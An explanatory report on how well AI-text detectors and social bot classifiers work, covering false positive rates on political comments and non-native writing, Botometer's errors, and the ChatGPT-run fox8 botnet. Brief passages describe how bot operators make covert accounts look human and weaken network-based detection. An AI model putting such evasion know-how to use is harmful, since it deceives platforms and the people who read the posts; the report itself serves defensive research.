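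Pooling also requires several posts known to come from the same source. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) contrasts Twitter bots, which supply as many samples as an investigator wants, with a student's essay, of which there is only one. A new account that leaves one comment under a news article also provides only one sample. If an operator runs 1,000 accounts that post once each, an investigator can pool the posts only after working out that the accounts belong together.

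## How often is human writing labelled as AI-written?

Averaging an account's posts helps only if the detector classifies ordinary people's writing correctly, and published false positive rates range from 0% to 100%. Most of that variation comes from the choice of detector and how closely the text resembles the writing used to set the detector's threshold. Some comes from who is writing, and some from disagreement about whether a person who had help from a language model counts as a human writer.

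### Political comments from 2019

Dutta and colleagues tested detectors on political argument, where wrongly flagging a comment could silence someone. They collected 60,000 YouTube comments, split equally among the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, and over 400,000 Reddit comments, mostly from r/Democrat, r/Republicans and r/BlackPeopleTwitter. They compared comments from 2019 with comments from 2024, treating posts older than modern language models as human. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, so a few of the earlier comments could in theory be machine-made, but there can't have been many.

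The researchers excluded comments of 50 tokens or fewer (roughly 40 English words) because detectors made even more mistakes on these. Many real comments are shorter than that, so the published figures probably overstate the detectors' accuracy.

Two of the detectors, Binoculars and RADAR, can be used without further training. Binoculars compares a text's predictability with that of a model's own output. RADAR's developers trained it against a paraphrasing program that was being trained to evade it. RAIDAR and Ghostbuster need training first. RAIDAR has a language model rewrite the text and measures how much changes, since models tend to change little in machine-written text. Ghostbuster feeds the text to several weaker language models and trains a classifier on the probabilities they give each word. Dutta and colleagues trained both on the datasets from the detectors' original papers and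 set them to flag 1% of the human text in those datasets.

RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged between 9% and 21% of the 2019 comments as AI-written. Binoculars flagged 15% of r/Democrat comments and RADAR flagged 62%. Nearly all of these flags were false positives.

| Detector | r/Democrat | r/Republicans | r/BlackPeopleTwitter | CNN | MSNBC | Fox News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIDAR | 17.9% | 11.2% | 8.7% | 13.9% | 16.9% | 14.8% |
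| Ghostbuster | 13.3% | 18.1% | 12.5% | 17.3% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Binoculars | 15.2% | 14.6% | 21.4% | – | – | – |
| RADAR | 62.5% | 40.0% | 72.9% | 66.0% | 69.2% | 65.6% |

One human comment that a detector labelled as AI-written is a rant in capital letters about entering "MOP BOSS MODE" to clean up after someone's crimes and bribes.

False positives can inflate estimates of how much AI text is in circulation. Binoculars flagged 15.2% of r/Democrat comments from 2019 and 15.1% from 2024, so the better estimate of the AI-written share in 2024 is about zero, not the one in seven that the 2024 rate alone would suggest. On r/Republicans its rate fell from 14.6% to 10.0%, so subtracting the 2019 rate would give a negative share of AI text. The false positive rate must therefore have changed between the two years, or the samples were too small to measure it well.

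### How a 1% threshold flagged up to 21%

To set a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, a researcher scores a batch of human texts and picks the score that only 1% of them exceed. The detectors' original datasets contain material such as student essays, news articles and short stories. Political comments may not score the same way.

If the scores of human essays follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them sits 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If human comments have the same spread but score one standard deviation higher on average, 9% of them cross the threshold. If they score one and a half higher, 20% do. Because a strict threshold lies in the thin tail of the curve, a moderate shift in style multiplies the share of human writing labelled as AI-written.

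Comments probably differ from the training texts in a way that makes them harder to classify correctly. Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, found that detectors handled complex texts well but were prone to misclassify easy-to-read ones, and most comments are easier to read than essays.

In other studies, RADAR's error rate varied widely with the type of text. It flagged 88% of academic manuscripts from before ChatGPT in *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026). In *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), it flagged about 1% of human-written news articles, but it also missed about 95% of the AI-written ones. Binoculars showed the opposite pattern, flagging 15% to 21% of the Reddit comments and almost none of the academic manuscripts.

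Dutta and colleagues tried to repair RAIDAR by repeatedly retraining it, each time adding the old comments it most confidently called AI to its training data with the label "human". Its false positive rate fell from 14.8% to 9.3% on Fox News comments and from 16.9% to 15.3% on MSNBC comments. Both rates are still at least nine times the intended rate. The features that RAIDAR measures are often similar in misclassified human comments and real AI text, which limits how much retraining can help.

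### Do detectors flag one political side more?

Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors are slightly more likely to flag liberal discussion than conservative discussion. Their tables support this for some detectors and contradict it for others.

RADAR flagged r/Democrat comments more often than r/Republicans comments, by 22 percentage points. RAIDAR's gap was 7 points. Each Reddit figure has a margin of error of about ±3 to 4 points, which corresponds to a sample of roughly 500 comments, so these two gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Binoculars differed by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance at this sample size. Ghostbuster flagged r/Republicans comments more often, by 5 points.

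The YouTube results are just as mixed. RAIDAR, Ghostbuster and RADAR all flagged MSNBC comments more often than Fox News comments, by 2 to 4 points, but only Ghostbuster's gap is clearly larger than the margins of error. The researchers class both MSNBC and CNN as liberal, but RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged CNN comments less often than Fox News comments.

The researchers acknowledge that a forum's politics is only a rough guide to the politics of the people who comment there. The forums may also differ in topic, tone and comment length, which could affect a detector's scores. Basu and colleagues tested four open detectors on about 26,500 articles that earlier researchers had labelled left-leaning or right-leaning. The detectors' error rates differed greatly, but none flagged left-leaning articles more than 2 percentage points more often than right-leaning ones. Edited journalism is very different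 from Reddit comments, so this result doesn't show that the detectors are unbiased on comments. I would put little weight on a general bias against liberals, and more on the risk that a particular detector skews moderation on a particular forum.

The claim about Black discussion also holds for some detectors but not others. RADAR and Binoculars flagged r/BlackPeopleTwitter more often than either political forum, while RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged it less often than either. The commenters' race was not recorded. Basu and colleagues did know the race of the students in their study, and all four of their detectors flagged essays by African American students slightly less often than essays by white students.

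Dialect seems to matter more than race. One of those detectors, a classifier called Desklib, flagged 80% of short messages in African American Vernacular English and 65% of those in standard American English. Another, E5-small, flagged 29% and 3%. The two sets of messages came from separate collections, so they may differ in more than dialect, but both detectors clearly handle informal writing badly. Desklib also flagged 88% of a set of messages in Gen Z slang.

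The evidence on LGBTQ+ discussion is more consistent. On all three news channels, RAIDAR, Ghostbuster and RADAR flagged comments from 2019 about LGBTQ+ people more often than comments in general. Ghostbuster's rate rose from 17–21% to 27–30%, RAIDAR's from 14–17% to 19–21%, and RADAR's only from 66–69% to 69–70%. But Dutta and colleagues selected these comments by subject, so some may come from LGBTQ+ people and others from people attacking them. The result shows that false positives are more common on this topic, but not whose comments are mislabelled most often.

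### Commercial detectors on everyday writing

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, got much better results. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, half from novels and the rest from news, blogs, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants. They tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa-base, an older open classifier trained on GPT-2's output.

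When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each type of text, Pangram flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages as AI-written. GPTZero's highest rate was 2.4% and Originality.ai's was 2.2%, both on reviews. RoBERTa-base flagged between 31% and 78%. Using the correct labels to choose thresholds makes every detector look better, but the commercial ones also did well at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. RoBERTa-base flagged 95% at that threshold.

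Among human-written texts under 50 words, Pangram flagged no blog or news passages, 1.9% of product reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews. GPTZero's rates were as high as 3.3%, and Originality.ai did not score some passages because they were too short. These are good results, but they come from only about 160 passages. The news group seems to have contained just nine, and a detector that flags none of nine human texts could still have a false positive rate of 28%.

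In tests from 2026, the best commercial detectors rarely flagged long human texts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages of about 500 words, written by well-known writers before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts from a collection that includes Reddit posts.

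None of this can confirm the figures that companies advertise. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists some, including GPTZero's claim of a 0.08% false positive rate. At that rate, a sample of 495 passages would have about a 67% chance of containing no errors. At three times that rate, the chance would still be about 30%, so an error-free sample of this size can't show which rate is right.

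Desai and colleagues tested whether old texts are also easier for general-purpose AI models because the models can infer from a date such as 2015 that a person wrote the text. They changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four verdicts on who wrote the prose, about as many as when the researchers simply asked again. On the newer news articles, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of those that Pangram considered human, and other general-purpose models flagged up to 5%.

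### Why the two studies disagree

Dutta and colleagues and Jabarian and Imas differ in tools, in text types and in length, and each of these matters.

The choice of detector explains much of the difference in results. RoBERTa-base performed very poorly on the same passages that Pangram classified almost perfectly, so the passages can't be the cause. Dutta and colleagues tested only research detectors with public code, and no commercial products.

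How often detectors mislabel human writing also depends on the type of text, as the RADAR and Binoculars results show. Jabarian and Imas chose their best thresholds using the same kinds of text they then tested, whereas RAIDAR and Ghostbuster were tested on political comments with thresholds set on other kinds of writing. The commercial detectors did well at a fixed threshold, which suggests that their developers had trained them on a wide enough range of writing.

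Length probably explains some of the rest. In Jabarian and Imas' sample, the human novel excerpts averaged 967 words and the product reviews 80, while the other study accepted comments as short as about 40 words. Neither study ran Pangram on thousands of old political comments, which would show how well the best detectors do in political debate.

### Capping false positives

Detectors' scores are not comparable, since 0.7 from one company may mean something different from 0.7 from another. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that a platform or school first set a policy cap, which is the largest share of human texts it will tolerate being flagged, such as 0.5%. It then runs each detector on human texts of the kind it will be judging, and raises each threshold until the detector meets the cap. Finally, it compares how much AI text each detector still catches.

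When detectors were allowed to label at most 0.5% of human passages as AI-written, Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.4% of AI passages, depending on which model wrote them, and Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of them, even though it looked like a good detector at its normal threshold. It gave about 14 of the 1,992 human passages (0.7%) scores close to the maximum, and any threshold high enough to exclude those passages also excluded every AI passage. When the limit was 1%, GPTZero could use its normal threshold and missed at most 3% of AI passages.

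The cap on false positives is useful for choosing between detectors, but it holds only for the kind of text used to set it. The trainable detectors in Dutta and colleagues' audit were capped at 1%, but their false positive rates on political comments were 9 to 21 times higher. A forum could avoid this by using its own old posts to set the cap. It would need many of them. Even if a detector mislabelled none, it would take about 600 human-written posts to show that its false positive rate is probably below 0.5%, and about 30,000 to show that it is probably below 0.01%, the strictest cap that Jabarian and Imas tried.

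A detector can also meet a cap on its overall false positive rate while flagging a small group far more often than everyone else. Suppose 5% of a forum's members write in a style that the detector flags 5% of the time, and it flags everyone else 0.25% of the time. The overall rate is 0.49%, which meets the 0.5% cap, but the detector is 20 times as likely to flag a member of the small group as anyone else.

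### People writing in a second language

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case that detectors mislabel some groups' writing more often than others'. They ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

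The researchers blamed low perplexity, which means that the wording is predictable. Second-language writers tend to use a smaller range of words, and the detectors were more likely to flag predictable wording as AI-written. To test this explanation, they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the average false positive rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 57%. The study was small and the detectors are now old, but the experiment is good evidence that word choice drove the results.

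Newer tests find the same bias, but it is usually much smaller. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on student essays. According to Pindrop, the researchers' company, most of the detectors flagged English learners' essays more often, but usually by a small amount. Basu and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the writing assistant Grammarly, also found a gap with all four detectors they tested. Desklib, the most accurate on essays, flagged 23% of English learners' essays and 15% of other students'. The other three had gaps of 2 to 6 points, but they flagged at least a third of everyone's essays, so they were unusable for either group.

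The gap between native and non-native writers also seems to depend on text length. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words. This is reassuring for essays but not for online comments, almost all of which are shorter than that. The paper also notes that evidence of detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI had been anecdotal.

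Comparisons between groups of writers don't show whether differences come from language, subject or the kind of task. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two versions of each document. They obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works, along with the versions corrected by its native-speaker editors. They ran thirteen open detectors on both versions. On the originals from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple word-probability method, with Fast-DetectGPT at 25%.

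When native speakers corrected non-native writers' English, the share of texts labelled as AI-written fell from 17% to 8% for MAGE, a trained classifier, but rose from 25% to 32% for Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT's rate probably rose because it scores how predictable a text is, and correcting grammar removes odd phrasings to which a language model assigns low probability. Liang and colleagues had instead changed the vocabulary, which makes a text less predictable. Non-native writing can therefore look more machine-like in one respect and less so in another, and each detector weighs these differently.

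The writing task may also matter. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian, argues that part of the apparent bias against a group may come from the conditions in which its members usually write. Exam essays, for example, follow strict conventions whoever writes them. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) goes further, arguing that detectors largely measure how typical a text is, so they can't stop penalising people who write typically without losing the signal they depend on. But commercial detectors' very low error rates on long texts suggest that detectors can still improve a lot before reaching any such limit, at least on texts of that length.

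### People who write with AI's help

People agree that a detector is wrong when it flags a text that a person wrote alone, but they disagree about texts that a person drafted and then asked a chatbot to correct, translate or rephrase.

Desai and colleagues compared detectors on test collections that count a human text as AI prose after any editing by a language model, even though the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after more editing than that, so they didn't score it on these lightly edited documents. The six leading general-purpose models labelled 77% to 81% of these documents as AI prose. The test counts those labels as correct, but many of the people who wrote the drafts would call them false accusations.

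Whether AI-polished writing counts as human can affect a detector's false positive rate more than improving the detector does. Suppose real people post 10,000 comments and use AI to polish 2,000 of them. A detector flags 80% of the polished comments and 0.5% of the rest, or 1,640 in total. If polished comments count as AI text, the false positive rate is 40 out of 8,000, or 0.5%. If they count as human, the rate is 1,640 out of 10,000, or 16.4%.

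Pangram and GPTZero can label a passage "mixed", but people using them still have to decide how to treat that label. Epoch AI counted it as an error for both human and AI passages, since none of its passages were mixed. Some academic conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with AI but not generate them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which tested GPTZero and Pangram among other detectors, argues that such rules can't be enforced yet.

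Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap on false positives where light AI help is acceptable, because detectors are then unlikely to flag text that someone has only run through a spelling or grammar checker. The cap does much less to protect people who post machine translations of their own words.

Liang and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that second-language writers might need AI to make their own English look human. But today's best detectors seldom flag unaided writing at the lengths researchers have tested well, so asking a chatbot for better English is now more likely to cause a flag than to prevent one.

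One solution is to judge who had the ideas separately from who chose the words, as Desai and colleagues asked models to do. They defined ideas as what the author decided to say, including the claims and their order. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited the ideas to a person 99% of the time. Who had the ideas may be the better question for public debate, because someone who posts a translation of their own opinion is still speaking for themselves. But the test documents were much longer than a typical comment, and a 25-word reply may contain a single idea that thousands of other people share.

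## How well can automated accounts be recognised from their behaviour?

A 25-word reply contains very little evidence for a text detector to use, but the account that posted it also has a creation date, a posting rhythm, followers and earlier posts. Researchers have used such traces to look for automated accounts since about 2010. Most of them studied Twitter, now X, because its data were easy to collect, and much of what they learned predates language models that could run an account.

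### How an account classifier works

The best-known tool is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University built to score Twitter accounts. By 2022 it was handling about a quarter of a million queries a day. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), written by three of its developers, explains how it works. Botometer downloads an account's 200 most recent tweets, along with tweets that mention it, and computes more than 1,000 numerical features from them. Some describe the profile, such as the account's age and whether it still has the default picture. Others describe when and how often the account posts, who its contacts are, the shape of its retweet network, the parts of speech it uses and the mood of its tweets.

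A random forest, which is a large set of decision rules learned from accounts labelled as bot or human, then scores the account. Each rule checks a few features and classifies the account as bot or human. The more rules classify it as a bot, the closer the score is to 1. Version 4, released in 2020, has a separate forest for each kind of bot, because a fake follower and a spammer may have little in common. The wording features only work in English, so Botometer also gives a second score without them.

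As with text detectors, a Botometer score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot. To estimate that probability, Botometer combines the score with an assumption about how common bots are. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) put the assumed share at 15% in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. In the developers' example, 90% of accounts with a score of 0.96 or more are bots. The remaining 10% is the share of flags that are wrong, though the developers call it a false positive rate. If bots made up 2% of accounts instead of 15%, only about half of the accounts with such a score would be bots.

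The user's choice of threshold can also reverse a study's findings. To demonstrate this, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer collected 2,000 tweets about each of the cryptocurrencies Shiba Inu and Floki, and 2,000 about Apple's shares. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots had posted a larger share of the tweets about each cryptocurrency than of those about Apple. With a threshold of 0.7, their share was largest for Apple. The ranking changed because many accounts tweeting about the cryptocurrencies scored around 0.6, while more of those tweeting about Apple scored close to 1. A study that used only one threshold would have reported only one of these rankings, and the developers recommend trying several.

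### What an account's connections add

Botometer reduces an account's network to summary figures, such as how many followers its contacts typically have, whereas a graph neural network uses the individual connections. The graph neural network starts with a list of numbers describing each account, then repeatedly combines each account's list with those of its contacts. After two rounds, an account's list also reflects its contacts' contacts, and a classifier uses it to label the account. Some versions, such as BotRGCN, treat following and being followed as separate kinds of connection, which is useful because few accounts can get a celebrity to follow them, though any account can follow a celebrity.

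Detection based on the connections between accounts can expose an account that has an ordinary profile but sits among suspicious ones. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) notes that bots tend to form dense clusters that differ statistically from human networks. An operator can weaken this signal by making the bots follow and reply to real people, because the method then mixes those people's features into its representation of the bots. Researchers also need data on who is connected to whom, which a sample of posts under one news story doesn't provide.

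### Unstable scores and German politicians

Version 4 of Botometer had an AUROC of 0.99 when its developers trained it on some of their labelled accounts and tested it on the rest. Outside researchers had already found much worse results with version 3. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) chose 4,134 accounts that ought to have been easy to classify: 516 German politicians, 502 members of the US Congress, 928 mostly self-declared bots, 27 German-language bots, and 2,161 accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled. They collected scores every day for three months in 2019.

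Botometer distinguished the members of Congress from the self-declared bots well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC was only 0.77 for the German politicians and the same bots. This score leaves out English wording, so a lack of German training data is a more likely explanation for the lower score than the German language itself.

The errors mattered more once Rauchfleisch and Kaiser adjusted the mix to 15% bots, their estimate for Twitter as a whole. They used a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of the German election had chosen to be cautious. Across all the datasets, 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. With German politicians as the human accounts, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 90% of the bots. These figures imply that Botometer wrongly flagged only about 2.5% and 5.6% of the human accounts,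 but it caught so few bots that these errors still made up a large share of its flags.

Scores also changed from day to day, partly because Botometer always uses an account's latest tweets. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots were above the threshold for being counted as a bot on some days and below it on others, as were 7% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the members of Congress.

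Botometer's developers replied that some of the politicians might have automated part of their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged, and found one who might fit that description, because her Facebook posts went to Twitter automatically. Most of the others had hardly tweeted during the period.

The developers later added the politicians and bots from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study to version 4's training data. That probably helped Botometer with similar accounts, but nobody could use those accounts to test it again. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter in April 2018 but only 0.4% in May 2019, and they suspect that the developers had trained it on those accounts between those dates. If so, the training partly explains the good result for US politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's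 study, which took place around the same time in 2019.

### The search for a single social bot

Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist, and Michael Kreil, a data journalist, asked whether the accounts counted as bots in published studies were really bots. They defined a social bot as an automated account that poses as a person to steer opinion.

One of the studies estimated that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties, or about 83,000 accounts, were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. The researchers did not share their list of accounts, so Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same threshold of 0.76. This time Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 followers, or 52%. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score, examined every 2,500th by hand, 109 in total, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had posted only one tweet,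 which was enough by itself to give an account a score near the maximum.

Gallwitz and Kreil did have access to the list of 197,971 supposed bots from the second study, which was about vaccines. They picked 132 of these at regular intervals, and 121 of those accounts still existed. People ran 116 of them with no sign of automation. These people included a paediatric nurse, a former World Health Organization director and a medical student in Rwanda. The other five accounts used some automation, for example to post job openings, but none was spreading claims against vaccines.

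These results rule out the published estimates, but not the presence of some bots. Finding no bots in a sample of 109 is compatible with a bot share of up to about 2.7%, or some 7,300 of the flagged party followers. Eleven accounts in the vaccine sample had disappeared before anyone could inspect them, and bots are probably more likely than people to disappear. Gallwitz and Kreil also inspected only accounts that Botometer had flagged, so they could not find any bots it had missed.

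They also objected on theoretical grounds that choosing a threshold amounts to assuming how common bots are, which is what the researcher wants to measure. This is a good argument against simply counting flags, but it does not rule out every estimate, because the Rogan–Gladen correction makes no assumption about how common bots are. The correction does need error rates that fit the accounts under study. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's German results imply that Botometer flagged about 10% of bots and 6% of people at the 0.76 threshold. A detector with those rates would flag about 6% to 10% of any population, yet Botometer flagged 52% of the party followers at the same threshold in the same spring. Error rates measured on politicians clearly did not hold for ordinary followers, many of whom rarely tweeted.

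Yang, Ferrara and Menczer accuse some critics of cherry-picking small groups of accounts with many errors in order to dismiss the whole field. The criticism is partly fair for tests on lists of Nobel laureates or journalists, including those run by Gallwitz and Kreil. But it applies poorly to their two main samples, which they drew at fixed intervals from all the accounts that Botometer had flagged.

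The tool's developers advise researchers to avoid thresholds where possible and compare the scores of whole groups, such as accounts discussing a topic and a suitable baseline. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already argued against this, because their groups of human accounts had different scores even though none contained bots. Both the developers and their critics recommend that researchers label a sample of the accounts they are studying by hand before trusting the tool.

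### What the benchmarks were measuring

Hays and colleagues explained why tools with near-perfect test results failed in use. They originally wanted to remove bots from a dataset before studying harmful information, according to Walsh's *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*, an article on the website of MIT's business school. When an off-the-shelf model immediately reached 99% accuracy, they assumed they had made a mistake.

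On most collections of labelled accounts, a few yes/no questions did nearly as well as the best published models. In TwiBot-20, a widely used set of Twitter accounts, asking only whether an account had Twitter's verification badge gave 82% accuracy, about five points below the best model. TwiBot-20's creators had started from well-known verified users and automatically labelled every verified account human, so the badge partly reflected their labelling method.

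Another test showed how much the collections differ. Hays and colleagues trained a short decision tree to identify which of seven collections a spam bot came from, and it was right 97% of the time. The differences included language and activity: spammers in one collection tweeted mainly in Italian, and those in another had liked several tweets while other spammers had not.

This doesn't prove that Botometer relied on such quirks to the same degree. Hays and colleagues did not run Botometer, and the models they tested on collections outside the training data used at most four features, such as the number of followers. But Botometer was trained on several of the same collections, and its AUROC of 0.99 came from testing on accounts from the collections it was trained on.

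### Accounts run by language models

The first accounts known to use language models were identified because their own posts or descriptions revealed it. In 2021, researchers published a dataset that included 23 Twitter accounts that said they generated their tweets with GPT-2 or older methods. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found a much larger covert network by searching Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. Over 9,000 accounts had posted it. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters seemed to be people sharing something ChatGPT had written. Among the others, Yang and Menczer noticed accounts that repeatedly linked to the same three dubious news sites. They found 1,140 accounts that linked to these sites and named the network fox8 after one of the sites, fox8.news.

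Each bot looked fairly normal on its own. Most of the accounts were over seven years old, and they averaged 74 followers and 150 tweets. They mixed original tweets, replies and retweets, and posted stolen selfies. Botometer, whose training data predated ChatGPT, flagged almost none of them at a threshold of 0.5. Yang and Menczer write that even human experts could not easily tell whether an individual account was a bot. This is a problem for anyone repeating Gallwitz and Kreil's method now, because an account that shows an inspector no sign of automation may still be run by a language model.

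They next tried to detect the bots from their text. They scored each tweet with OpenAI's detector of the time and averaged the scores for each account. They chose the threshold that worked best on a balanced set of the 1,140 bots and 1,140 human accounts, where the result was moderately good, with an F1 score of 0.84 (a measure that combines precision and the true positive rate). They then applied it to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 of them, or 41%. When they inspected the 250 with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. Short human replies caused many of the errors. "Thank you" and "amen", for example, each scored above the threshold.

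Fox8 is still one of the few collections of real accounts run by language models. Its bot labels are fairly reliable, since the accounts shared links, behaviour and messages that gave them away. But the bots all come from one careless operator who mostly promoted cryptocurrency. The human accounts come from four older collections, and their tweets date from years before ChatGPT. A detector can therefore separate the two groups by topic or date without learning anything general about language models.

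*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of the same name, trained on this collection, that combines three kinds of evidence. The first is profile details, including the account's age and the wording of its bio. The second is how much a compression program can shrink a record of the account's activity, written as a string of letters: O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply. Repetitive behaviour compresses well, so heavy compression suggests that the account is automated. The third is the scores that two text detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and the older GLTR, give the account's tweets.

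Wang and colleagues compared it with other detectors on Fox8-23, and on BotSim-24, in which the bots come from a simulation.

| Method | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Bot | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| TRACE-Bot using profile data only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| CACL, a graph-based method | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| BotRGCN, one of three versions tested | 97.4% | 65.5% |
| UnDBot, a graph-based method that needs no labels | 52.0% | 50.0% |

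TRACE-Bot's accuracy on Fox8-23 works out to seven mistakes on 456 test accounts. Graph-based methods ranged from almost as good to useless, and UnDBot flagged nearly every account as a bot. But a version of TRACE-Bot using only profile data did as well as the full system on the real accounts and better on the simulated ones. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that profiles are highly informative. It could equally mean that TRACE-Bot learned what one operator's profiles look like. The example they analyse is an account called "BTC Hope", whose bio is a list of cryptocurrency buzzwords.

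Their test could not distinguish between these explanations, because they split the accounts at random into training and test sets. Both sets contained fox8 bots, so TRACE-Bot only had to recognise more accounts from a network it had been trained on. They did not test whether it could detect a network run by someone else. TRACE-Bot also wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the human accounts. With the same error rates on a live platform where perhaps 2% of accounts are bots, only about 53% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

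*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* argues that splitting data randomly into training and test sets makes detectors look better than they are. It recommends training on one election and testing on a later one, or training on X and testing on another network. It also recommends including very active genuine users among the human accounts, since these are the people a detector is most likely to mistake for bots.

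Some newer studies test detectors on bots from outside the training data, though they have to compromise on ground truth. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) trains detectors on TwiBot-22, a collection of real Twitter accounts, and tests them on four simulated networks of bots run by language models. The researchers know which accounts are bots, but not whether real operators' bots behave the same way. La Gatta et al. trained their detectors on old Twitter collections and also applied them to campaigns absent from that data.

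*Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) tries to fix the problem that Hays and colleagues identified. It fine-tunes a small language model on 15 combined collections and penalises the model for learning features that reveal which collection an account came from. In principle, this forces the model to rely on differences between bots and people that hold across collections. However, 14 of the 15 collections date from 2020 or earlier, and only fox8 contains bots run by modern language models.

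General-purpose language models have been worse at judging accounts than at judging long texts. La Gatta et al. gave versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, two families of open models, a few labelled examples and asked them to classify accounts. On TwiBot-20 this approach found 62% of the bots, and 73% of the accounts it flagged were bots. On an older collection the figures were 46% and 58%. BotBuster, a detector they had trained for the purpose, did better on every collection they used. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, so today's would probably do better.

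A good test would need confirmed bots from several unrelated operators and ordinary people discussing the same subjects in the same weeks. Outsiders have found it harder to collect such data since Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023.

### What platforms can see

Platforms have evidence that outside researchers cannot get, including which devices and internet addresses an account uses, how many other accounts share them, and whether posts arrive through the ordinary app or from a program. This evidence can expose an account even if a language model writes its posts in a convincingly human style, for example when the account logs in from the same server as 500 others. Platforms should therefore be much better at finding bots than Botometer was, but they rarely publish the figures that would show it.

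In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using AI to reply to people, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, said that programmatic AI replies "without a human in the loop" went against X's mission. The report doesn't explain how X detected the accounts or give an error rate.

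The 42,000 removals show only that X acted on a large scale. Nobody can calculate the true positive rate without knowing how many AI reply accounts remain, and one user responded that it felt as if there were millions more. Calculating the precision would require knowing how many of the removed accounts belonged to people. The removals also can't serve as a count of covert bots, because Bier's description would cover a hobby account set up with no wish to deceive anyone.

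Hays and colleagues point out that platforms may have an incentive to misrepresent how many bots they have. They want companies to share reliably labelled data so that outsiders can at least test their own tools. Schutzman, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the alternative is to keep looking for election misinformation bots with data from ten years ago.

### One in four replies in Georgia

Companies outside the platforms also sell estimates of how many accounts are fake. On 2 November 2026, the night before the US midterm elections, the Atlanta television station WSB-TV reported one such estimate for Georgia's race for governor. According to *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), the company Cyabra found that, during periods that included debate week, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts it classified as inauthentic. The accounts attacked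 both candidates. Cyabra did not establish who ran them or whether they were in the United States.

The report gives no error rates, so the table below applies the prevalence formula to a flagged share of 25% with a plausible range of assumed rates. It shows how much the estimated prevalence depends on them.

| Assumed false positive rate | Inauthentic share if the system catches 80% | Inauthentic share if it catches 50% |
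|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 49% |
| 5% | 27% | 44% |
| 10% | 21% | 38% |
| 20% | 8% | 17% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

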